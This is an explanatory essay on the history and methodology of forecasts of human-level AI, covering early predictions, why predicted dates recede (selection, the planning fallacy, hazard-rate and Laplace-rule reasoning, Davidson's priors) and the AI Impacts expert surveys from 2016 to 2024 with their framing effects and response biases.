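AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and some statements that weren't about general AI from the original 95 entries. It also added a few missing predictions, which brought the total to 65. In this version, the median time between when a prediction was made and the date it gave was thirty years.

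If AI always seems the same distance away, the predicted wait should not shrink over time. AI Impacts found that it hadn't, as people writing before and after 2000 expected similar waits. Open Philanthropy judged by eye from a chart that the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for the wait to change. Six predictions from before 1980, the era of Simon, Good and Minsky, all gave waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years. The chance of that happening by luck is 0.5^6, or 1.6%, so the earliest predictors probably were unusually optimistic.

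Even a clean collection of predictions can be unrepresentative. Muehlhauser found that three groups had made 46 of the 65 predictions, or about 70%. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, and 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s. The other 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012 with a varied group that included a historian and a Fields Medal-winning mathematician.

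The people who searched for predictions had close links to two of these groups. MIRI, which commissioned the search, had created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the futurist group. Muehlhauser, who helped commission the collection, thinks people with contacts in machine learning might have found a quite different set of predictions. He advised against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection.

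People who choose to publish a date may also differ from people who give one when asked. To check this, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people:

| Survey | Median in similar public statements | Median in the survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers interviewed by Kruel | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years later |
| AGI researchers interviewed by Kruel | 2033 | 2031 | 2 years earlier |
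| AGI researchers, 2009 | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years later |
| William Bainbridge's survey, mostly of people outside AI | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years later |

In three more surveys, the medians fell within the range AI Impacts expected from public statements. AI Impacts estimated that survey predictions were about a decade later overall than public statements, but warned that the matching was rough. The true difference could be larger, because people who say that AI will exist by 2060 may privately expect it much sooner, while the surveys often asked directly for the year by which AI had a 50% chance of existing.

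Surveying researchers doesn't remove every bias, because people who are optimistic about AI are probably more likely to become AI researchers. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts guesses that this makes the median date earlier by less than a few decades. The collection shows a similar pattern within the field. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date for AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than for other AI researchers.

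### The 1972 poll

One early survey gives some idea of what less famous researchers thought. Donald Michie, a British researcher in machine intelligence, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to his field. It asked how long it would take to build computing systems with adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser gives the percentages from a table in Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. Of the respondents, 27% expected such systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

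Michie published little about the method, and according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The respondents don't seem to have stated how confident they were. They also appear to have had only five options, so someone who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Still, MIRI considered the sample more representative than those in other surveys.

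The poll has little effect on Armstrong and Sotala's results, because Armstrong's rule for surveys combined all 67 scientists' answers into a single prediction, weighted the same as one of Good's guesses. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, found that the poll also seemed to have been added to the collection a second time by accident, under other names. Apart from the poll, the collection had only eleven predictions from before 1980. The poll had about six times as many respondents, and their median answer was fifty years. Grace concluded that researchers hadn't simply predicted "twenty years" every year since the Dartmouth workshop.

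Many prominent public predictions fit the saying, including Simon's in 1960 and Good's in 1959. Typical opinion in the field did not, at least in 1972, when only about a quarter of the computer scientists polled expected human-level AI within twenty years. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005, so nobody can say with much confidence what most researchers believed in between. Still, over the 43 years after the 1972 poll, the typical expected date moved back by 18 to 28 years, from a median of 2022 in that poll to between 2040 and 2050 in the recent surveys that Grace had gathered by 2015.

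## Why a predicted date can keep receding

Forecasters sometimes keep postponing a date because they are careless or dishonest, but honest people who misjudge the work will also keep postponing it, and so will some forecasters who make no mistake at all. The historical record can help to tell these explanations apart if we work out what each one implies about who gives which dates.

### Reputation and selection

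In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls two decades a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change. A technology that will have a big impact within five or ten years is usually already in limited use, and one that will reshape the world within fifteen probably exists as a laboratory prototype. Someone who predicts a date that close should therefore be able to point to early uses or a prototype. A forecaster who says twenty years can suppose that a string of breakthroughs, which nobody can yet describe, will have happened by then. Bostrom also mentions the cynical explanation that twenty years may be about what remains of a forecaster's career.

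Bostrom's point about careers can be tested. If forecasters chose dates that fall after they retire, older forecasters would predict shorter waits, since a 60-year-old would need a date only five or ten years away and a 35-year-old would need one at least thirty years away. In the collection of published predictions, age and predicted wait were almost uncorrelated. Simon doesn't fit the pattern either, since he was 41 when he made his ten-year chess prediction. Bostrom's other point, that twenty years leaves room for unspecified breakthroughs, is more plausible and doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest.

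Published dates can also bunch together without anyone choosing them strategically. Suppose a hundred researchers privately expect AI at dates spread evenly over the next hundred years, and journalists quote only those who expect it within forty. The median date in the newspapers will be about twenty years away. If a new generation with the same spread of opinions replaces them thirty years later, readers will again learn that AI is twenty years away, even though nobody has changed their mind. The typical researcher in both generations expects AI in fifty years, as the computer scientists in the 1972 poll did.

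AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists several reasons why early dates reach the public more often. For example, people tend to state beliefs they think others don't hold. AI Impacts (2015) adds that people who expect AI only in the distant future may never mention it, so nobody records a prediction from them. The same bias may affect forecasts over much shorter periods. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a blogger who checks forecasts every year found that recent predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated progress, but noted that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect striking progress.

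Selection explains why famous predictions were more optimistic than typical opinion, but it can't explain all of the error. AI Impacts estimates that it shifts the median prediction by less than a decade, while Simon's twenty-year forecast is already more than four decades overdue. Selection also can't explain why Good pushed back his own date, because the earlier and later predictions came from the same person.

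### Underestimating the work

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Armstrong and Sotala, citing a 1994 psychology paper, write that managers are often good at estimating the length of projects they aren't directly involved in. If the planning fallacy affects AI forecasts, the people trying to build human-level AI should give the earliest dates. AGI researchers do give earlier dates than other AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, those other AI researchers give dates several decades earlier than everyone else's. But this pattern could also arise because optimists enter the field or because insiders know more.

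Plans also go wrong because they leave out necessary tasks. A team might think human-level AI needs ten components, each of which takes two years to build, and so predict AI in twenty years. Ten years later, it has built five of them, exactly on schedule, but has discovered five more that it needs. Ten components remain, so the team again predicts AI in twenty years.

Early success makes this kind of mistake easier to make. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named it the "first-step fallacy", and Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who attacked AI research in 1965, made it central to his criticism. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Dreyfus's description of researchers who believe they are "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", so that any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey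 to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Each branch does bring the monkey measurably closer to the moon, but climbing can't take it beyond the top of the tree.

If researchers reason like this, their hopes should rise after impressive demonstrations and fall when they try to extend them, as happened in the 1970s. The computer scientist Danny Hillis, quoted by Muehlhauser, recalled visiting MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and finding the field in "explosive growth". When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". Bostrom explains that many early demonstrations were small systems built to refute skeptics who claimed that no machine could ever do some particular thing, which took only one success in a simplified setting.

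Muehlhauser expected to dislike Dreyfus's 1965 report but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s AI methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. However, Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods, and the failure of one method doesn't show that machines can't do the task. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm couldn't reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

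Mitchell, a computer scientist, lists three systems that people had described as a first step or a step toward something more general: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Deep Blue could only play chess, but GPT-3's successors can do far more than GPT-3 could, so at least some of what looked like progress in 2021 was the beginning of something larger. The fallacy is to assume that we know how far there is to go, and pointing it out doesn't show that a particular step leads nowhere.

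### Misjudging which tasks are hard

The AI founders tended to judge a task's difficulty by how hard people find it, which led to systematic errors. Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has had about a billion years to refine animals' perception and movement. Deliberate reasoning is much newer and relies on those older abilities. People are unaware of most of the work their brains do when they cross a room, so they leave it out of their estimates.

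Mitchell thinks two remarks made decades apart both vastly underestimate how complex unconscious thought is. Simon said that everything interesting in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, the time he said it takes to recognize your mother. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon.

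Moravec's paradox is a good explanation of why the founders' dates were too early, but a weaker one of why dates kept slipping. Someone who discovers that vision is hard should lengthen their forecast only once, and most researchers had made that correction, or something like it, by the mid-1970s. Which tasks are hard for machines has also changed since then. In 2021, Mitchell included carrying on a conversation among her examples of the hardest challenges for machines, and chatbots now do this routinely. Forecasts that exclude physical work, such as those for the automated coder, also avoid much of the difficulty Moravec described.

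Forecasters might have corrected their other errors sooner if they had received any feedback. In the psychological research that Armstrong and Sotala summarize, experts also tend to do better when they can break a task into parts and when they have aids such as formal models. The only clear advantage Armstrong and Sotala found in predicting AI's arrival is that people expect and tolerate errors.

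Lack of feedback is a strong reason to distrust experts' dates, but it doesn't explain why the dates would be too early. Forecasters without feedback could just as easily predict dates that are too late. Something else must push the errors in one direction, possibly the planning fallacy, selection, or both. Lack of feedback would then explain why the errors last so long.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", progress that comes from work and money, from "insight". People predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but their announced release dates are rarely absurd. Mathematicians, however, seldom predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. A forecaster who treats AI as grind therefore has to show that it needs no new insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters skip this step.

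### Waiting for something that could happen any year

If AI does depend on an insight that could come at any time, an honest forecaster might say "twenty years" for decades. The relevant quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that something happens in the coming year, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−ht). This falls to one half when

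t = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.693 / h

If a forecaster assumes a constant hazard rate of 3.5% a year, the median wait is always 0.693 / 0.035, or about twenty years. The forecaster can therefore predict 1980 in 1960 and 2046 in 2026 without being inconsistent.

The predicted date for solving a mathematical conjecture may also keep receding. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) cites a finding that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. If that chance is constant, the median further wait is about 118 years, whether the conjecture is new or a century old.

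A forecast based on a 3.5% annual hazard rate can be consistent and still be wrong. Someone who used that rate in 1960 would have given a chance of e^(−0.035 × 66), or about 10%, to seeing no human-level AI by 2026. That outcome is unlikely under the forecast, but not unlikely enough to refute it. A rival who put the rate at 1% would have given the same outcome a 52% chance. Someone who trusted both forecasters equally in 1960 should now trust the rival about five times as much. Anyone who still says "twenty years" therefore needs a better reason than the one available in 1960, such as evidence that the hazard rate has risen.

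A forecaster who doesn't know the hazard rate should lower their estimate of it with every year that passes without success. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this kind of problem, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AI, the rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, every possible value of that chance, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). The chance that the next m trials all fail is

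(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

This equals one half when m = n + 1, so after n years without success, the median further wait is n + 1 years. The table counts from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956.

| Year of forecast | Median date, constant 3.5% hazard rate | Median date, Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1980 | 1965 |
| 1980 | 2000 | 2005 |
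| 2000 | 2020 | 2045 |
| 2026 | 2046 | 2097 |

With a constant hazard rate, the predicted date recedes by one year per year, which is how fast Bostrom thinks it has receded since the 1940s. Under Laplace's rule, it recedes by two years per year. Good's predicted date receded at exactly that rate between 1962 and 1970, but two estimates for slightly different machines are not enough evidence that he reasoned this way.

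The surveys match neither calculation. Between the 1972 poll and 2015, the typical expert date receded by only about half a year per year. Then it moved almost twenty years closer between the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and December 2024. Neither calculation can produce an earlier date, because its only evidence is that AI hasn't arrived yet. The researchers must have been responding to something else, most likely AI's growing abilities.

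### Counting effort instead of years

Davidson, who worked at Open Philanthropy, started from Laplace's rule and then tried to fix it. By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. After 64 years of failure up to 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule absurdly implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. The rule's estimates also depend on how long a trial lasts. The chance of success in the first ten years is 91% with one-year trials, but 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

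Davidson's solution is to replace the initial 50% with a more sensible chance of success on the first trial, written as 1/N. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is 1/(N + n), and the median further wait is N + n − 1 trials. (Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.) To choose N, he looked at how often comparable projects succeed. He listed eleven major achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years, and also considered mathematical conjectures and the rarity of inventions that transform work. He calls all these arguments "fairly weak", but they led him to a central estimate of 1/300, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 4% and puts the median arrival date 363 years after 2020.

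This correction makes the predicted wait much longer. Davidson then shortens it by counting research effort instead of calendar years, because a year in which thousands of people work on AI is a more serious attempt than a year in which a few dozen do. He tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the field's total researcher-years to date.

In his central case, AI research grows by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for research and development in general. At 11%, research grows by 1% about two and a half times as often, so one year of AI research counts as two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years before 2020 then count as about 159 failed attempts, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40 new ones. The chance that one of the new attempts succeeds is 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, twice the previous figure. If research could keep growing that fast, the median further wait would fall from 363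 years to about 185.

Faster growth in the number of attempts means that more have already failed, as well as that more will be made in the future. It still raises the overall chance of success, because someone who expected to need hundreds of attempts isn't very surprised by another hundred failures.

Davidson also tried treating each 1% increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop an AI system as a trial. Chips were getting cheaper and budgets were growing, so he expected many such trials by 2036, and his central estimate rose to 15%. Part of the increase came from giving half the weight to versions that ignore most of the earlier failures, because they start counting only once computers had roughly the power of a brain. After combining the different ways of counting, and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs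 he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18% by 2036.

Davidson deliberately calculated these figures without considering how capable AI systems already were. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The same omission would make the estimates too low once AI systems came close to it.

Davidson's calculation is most useful for showing how little we can learn from past failure alone. If the chance of achieving AGI was 1 in 300 in the first year, 64 years without success reduce the annual chance only to 1 in 364. He concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% can't justify this mainly by the failures so far, and must have expected from the beginning that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

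### Moving targets

Some AI researchers complain that people stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. If "AI" means whatever computers can't do yet, it will never arrive. Chess is the usual example, since hardly anyone took Deep Blue's victory to mean that human-level AI had arrived.

A good reply to this complaint is that chess was a poor test. People used it because they thought only a generally intelligent machine could play at that level, and Deep Blue proved them wrong by winning without being able to do anything else. They then dropped chess for the same reason a doctor drops a blood test after finding that healthy patients also test positive.

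Mitchell makes a similar argument about language. By 2021 machines had outscored people on several tests with names like "reading comprehension", and news outlets reported that computers read better than humans. But the tests covered only very limited versions of those skills, and a system could often answer correctly using statistical patterns in the data, without having the skill.

This reply can become an excuse, because a determined skeptic can find fault with any test after a machine passes it. The best protection is to fix the target in advance, as the Forecasting Research Institute does by defining AGI in comparison with the professionals of 2025. Otherwise the target could move as jobs change, because people whose work is partly automated spend their time on whatever is left. Targets can also be made easier to reach. Mitchell mentions attempts to redefine "full self-driving" so that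 it would count as achieved, after carmakers missed their 2020 deadlines.

Moving targets don't rescue the famous failed predictions. The machines of 1980 fell far short of Simon's forecast even by the standards of 1960.

### What old failures imply about new forecasts

Bostrom points out that AI's failure to arrive when predicted doesn't mean it is impossible or will never arrive. He thinks progress was slow mainly because the technical problems were harder than the pioneers expected, which leaves open how hard the remaining problems are.

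Old failures count against a new forecast to the extent that it repeats their mistakes. A forecaster who extends a measured trend no longer relies on gut feeling, but still has to show that the trend leads to human-level work and doesn't stop short of it. A survey of everyone in a field avoids most of the bias toward publishing early dates, but the people who answer it still get no feedback on their predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known predictions and concluded that models do better than expert judgment. It also called for predictions of every kind to express more uncertainty. Using a model doesn't guarantee accuracy, and Moravec was already basing dates on computing power decades ago. But a model usually implies something about the years before the final date, so other people can check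 it without waiting for AI to arrive.

Past failure also affects the probability a forecaster should start with. A forecaster might start with Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036, which already accounts for the decades without AGI. Evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't would then raise the odds from 8:92 to 80:92, a probability of about 47%. Dismissing that evidence because earlier forecasters were wrong would count the same failures twice, unless it is the kind of evidence that misled them.

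## Surveys of researchers and panels of forecasters

A survey can also reach researchers who would never have published a prediction themselves. The longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts carried out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Newspapers quote the survey's median year, but some of the choices made in calculating it move it by decades.

### How the answers become a date

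AI Impacts sends its survey to everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain AI venues. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at five conferences and one journal (the first two rounds covered only two of the conferences). They found email addresses for 20,066 people, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 responses. To keep the survey short, they gave each participant a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 people forecast HLMI and 774 forecast FAOL.

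Participants also get one of two versions of every timing question, again at random. In the fixed-probabilities version, they say how many years it will take until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they give the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The other timing questions use 50 years instead of 40. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the surveyors kept it so that the results would stay comparable.)

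Suppose a researcher who took the 2023 survey got the fixed-probabilities version and answered 5, 20 and 50 years. She is hypothetical, but those were the median answers, according to Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the data for AI Impacts. She has given a probability for 2028, 2043 and 2073 and for no other year. To fill in the rest, the analysts fit a gamma distribution, a type of curve that statisticians often use for waiting times. Its density is

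f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

Here t is the wait in years, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that helps make the total probability 100%. The analysts choose the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences in probability between the curve and the three answers. With k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years, the curve gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 88% within 50, which is close to what the researcher said. The hazard rate would be constant if k were 1, but with k = 1.5 it starts at zero and climbs toward 1/θ, or about 6% a year.

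Finally, Grace and colleagues combine everyone's curves by averaging the probabilities for each calendar year. Averaging the years instead would not work, because some participants write "never" or "infinity", which the surveyors record as 100 million years. According to Adamczewski's figures, the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. The table shows the average probabilities for the hypothetical researcher and two invented colleagues, along with the median of the three.

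| Chance of HLMI | By 2033 | By 2043 | By 2063 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical researcher | 24% | 50% | 81% |
| Skeptical colleague | 1% | 4% | 15% |
| Optimistic colleague | 75% | 95% | 99% |
| Mean of the three | 33% | 50% | 65% |
| Median of the three | 24% | 50% | 81% |

A newspaper would report 2043 for this group whether the analysts used the mean or the median. But the mean gives a much higher chance of HLMI by 2033, because the optimist raises it, and a much lower chance by 2063, because the skeptic lowers it. In the real data, the mean also starts above the median and later falls below it.

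The researcher's curve also implies that she would have answered the fixed-years version with a 24% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 81% within 40. The median answers of the people who received that version were 10%, 30% and 50%. Grace and colleagues combined each half's curves separately. The combined curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years for the fixed-probabilities half and after 34 years for the fixed-years half. The surveyors assigned the versions at random, so the two halves should have held similar opinions. Grace and colleagues don't know which version gives more accurate forecasts, so they give both equal weight, and the published date falls between the two.

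### The dates since 2016

The fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table takes respondent numbers from that paper, dates for the earlier rounds from Grace and colleagues, and the date of the latest round from Portfolio.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | Years ahead | FAOL, 50% chance |
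|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | After 2121 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The expected date for HLMI is now about twenty years away, as in the old saying, but the researchers' wait has not been about twenty years in every round. In 2016 it was 45 years. The expected date hardly moved from 2016 to 2022, so the wait shrank only because time passed. Over the next two and a half years or so, the expected date moved 18 years earlier.

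Most of that change happened in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The surveyors had started inviting people from four more venues, but this doesn't seem to explain the change, since participants from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's. The framing effect can't explain it either, because even the longer of the two 2023 waits, 34 years, was shorter than the combined wait in 2022.

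Researchers changed their minds much less about particular tasks. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. On average, the expected dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. A task already expected within about ten years can't move 13 years closer, as HLMI did, but the wait for HLMI also shrank by a much larger share, about a third compared with about a tenth for such a task. Many researchers may have been changing their general sense of how far AI could go, rather than adding up progress on individual skills.

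The FAOL date has moved even more. In 2016 the median answers were 50 years until a 10% chance, 100 years until a 50% chance and 200 years until a 90% chance, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey. In the fixed-probabilities half of the 2023 survey, the medians were 40, 70 and 100 years.

AI Impacts published the newest forecasts in the series 21 months after the December 2024 survey that produced them. Researchers had previously changed their forecasts by 13 years in less time than that, so the survey may be a poor guide to what they think now.

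### The gap between tasks and occupations

A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. FAOL should therefore arrive with HLMI or before it. Instead, researchers put it 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024. The medians of the raw 2023 answers show how far apart the two groups were:

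| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI (tasks) | FAOL (occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

In the median answers, the date by which machines have a 90% chance of being able to do every task is twenty years earlier than the date by which they have a 50% chance of being able to do every job.

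Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes without settling on one. The HLMI question's assumption of undisrupted science could explain a little of the gap, but it could explain half a century or more only if participants thought a very long disruption was likely. People may also think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. This idea gets little support from another question, which asked participants to name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49. If participants had mainly had physical work in mind, more of them should have named plumbers or roofers.

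The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before forecasting FAOL, participants estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, so they have already spent several minutes thinking about difficult jobs. Participants who get the HLMI question don't have this preparation, and some may picture a generally clever machine without checking whether it can do everything. Some participants may also forecast adoption instead of feasibility. Both explanations are plausible, and the published results can't separate them. Asking half of the HLMI group about the same four occupations first would test whether question order matters.

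Other answers in the 2023 survey fit the HLMI date better than the date for full automation. Participants forecast when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. They expected it to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, write a high-quality machine learning paper in 19, and solve a famous open problem in mathematics, the most distant of the tasks, in 27. It would be odd for AI to manage all 39 by 2050 and still be unable to do every job until 2116, though 39 tasks are a tiny sample of what people do at work, and the date for full automation depends on the hardest task.

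Only the HLMI date gets much attention. Adamczewski looked at the first twenty papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for human-level AI, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. A reader of this literature would therefore learn that researchers expect full automation around 2047, but probably not that the same survey also produced a date of 2116.

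Such small differences in wording can change the answer so much that neither year precisely measures what researchers believe. Many of them probably have no settled belief until someone asks. But both the HLMI and FAOL dates moved much earlier between 2022 and 2024, and wording can't explain that change because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers' expectations have shifted than of when machines will be able to do everything.

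### Pooling the two questions

Adamczewski treated high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as two wordings of the same question. He pooled the answers, gave each wording equal weight, and took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. He also replaced the gamma distribution with a more flexible curve, because a gamma distribution has only two parameters and generally can't pass through three points. For example, one participant gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the gamma curve changed this to 99.98%.

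| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His calculation of the FAOL median with the original method comes out six years earlier than the published 2116.)

The flexible curves barely changed the combined result, because most of the gamma curves had fitted reasonably well. Switching from the mean to the median changed it a lot. With the mean, FAOL doesn't reach an 80% chance until 2843, because a minority of participants think it will take many centuries or never happen. The median doesn't depend on how extreme their answers are. Adamczewski says he has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it partly because it gives the same curve whether the analyst combines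 the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability.

Pooling the two groups' forecasts is also questionable. If the FAOL group misread the question and forecast when employers would adopt AI, the pooled result mixes forecasts of two different events, and the HLMI date alone would be a better estimate of feasibility. The FAOL date would be better if the HLMI group answered too quickly. The pooled median of 2073 is a sensible compromise if we can't tell which group understood the question better, but it contains no new information and shouldn't be treated as a third opinion.

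The reanalysis is most useful for showing how much participants disagreed. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For FAOL by 2100, the answers formed large clusters near 0% and 100%. The shaded band around the curve in the original charts is much narrower than this spread because it shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. The band got thinner in 2023 because more people took part, not because they agreed more.

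Researchers don't seem to realize how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked some participants how much their view of when HLMI would arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". But even among people who answered the same version of the timing question, estimates of the time until a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 years at the 85th.

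### Who answers, and who is missing

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. In December 2024 the rate was 10%. Portfolio reports 2,052 responses from 19,874 addresses, with 1,580 left after the surveyors removed people they had invited by mistake. The 90% who did not respond could in principle have quite different opinions.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's methods. The invitation to the 2023 survey gave its topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views about the dangers of AI couldn't easily tell that the survey would cover those dangers. The $50 payment was meant to attract people with no particular interest in the subject, and in a small trial it raised the response rate substantially. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. The FAQ also points out that a survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and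 colleagues, which was about 50% larger, had a response rate of only 4%.

AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't responded. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. As a rough estimate of the effect, if they made up 40% of respondents, they would have made up 0.40 / 0.84, or about 48%, of everyone invited. Weighting them at 48% would move the average date by about 0.08 × 11 years, which is less than one year.

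That is reassuring, but it covers only differences that the surveyors could look up. They can't check whether people who expect HLMI soon are more willing to spend 15 minutes forecasting it than people who think the idea is silly. The vague invitation should reduce this bias, though "the future of AI progress" probably still appeals more to people who expect a lot of progress.

The shortage of people from the leading AI companies may matter more. Portfolio reports that the surveyors think the 2024 sample probably contains too few of them, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Including more of them would probably make the forecast dates earlier. Anthropic's staff, for example, were far more likely than American workers in general to expect that AI would be able to do most of their current work by 2030.

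It is unclear whether including company researchers would make the forecasts more accurate. They work with systems that outsiders haven't seen, and they know what their colleagues will try next. But they also chose to work at companies whose success depends on rapid progress, so they may have been unusually optimistic to begin with. A separate question for company staff would at least show how much their forecasts differ from those of other researchers, which mixing them into the main sample would hide.

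### Whether AI researchers can forecast

The people AI Impacts surveys know a lot about AI, but as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, they are not known to be unusually good at forecasting. Experts in other subjects have often forecast poorly.

The usual argument for surveying researchers anyway is that when some guess too early and others too late, averaging partly cancels their errors. With 1,714 independent guesses, the error of the average would typically be about 41 times smaller than that of a single guess (the square root of 1,714). But averaging does not reduce errors that everyone shares, and the survey shows that such errors exist. The fixed-probabilities and fixed-years halves each had hundreds of participants, so random mistakes should have largely canceled in both, yet their combined estimates were 17 and 34 years. At least one of these estimates must be more than eight years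 from the best estimate, and more participants would not have corrected it.

People without training in AI can be even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others, who asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Graduates who first saw examples of the odds of rare events gave estimates that were lower than the others' by a factor of almost a million. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to working with numbers.

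### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to address the lack of forecasting skill by asking AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Its standing panel answers new questions every few months, mostly about events in the next few years, so the institute can eventually check who was right.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median year for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both medians are conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists.

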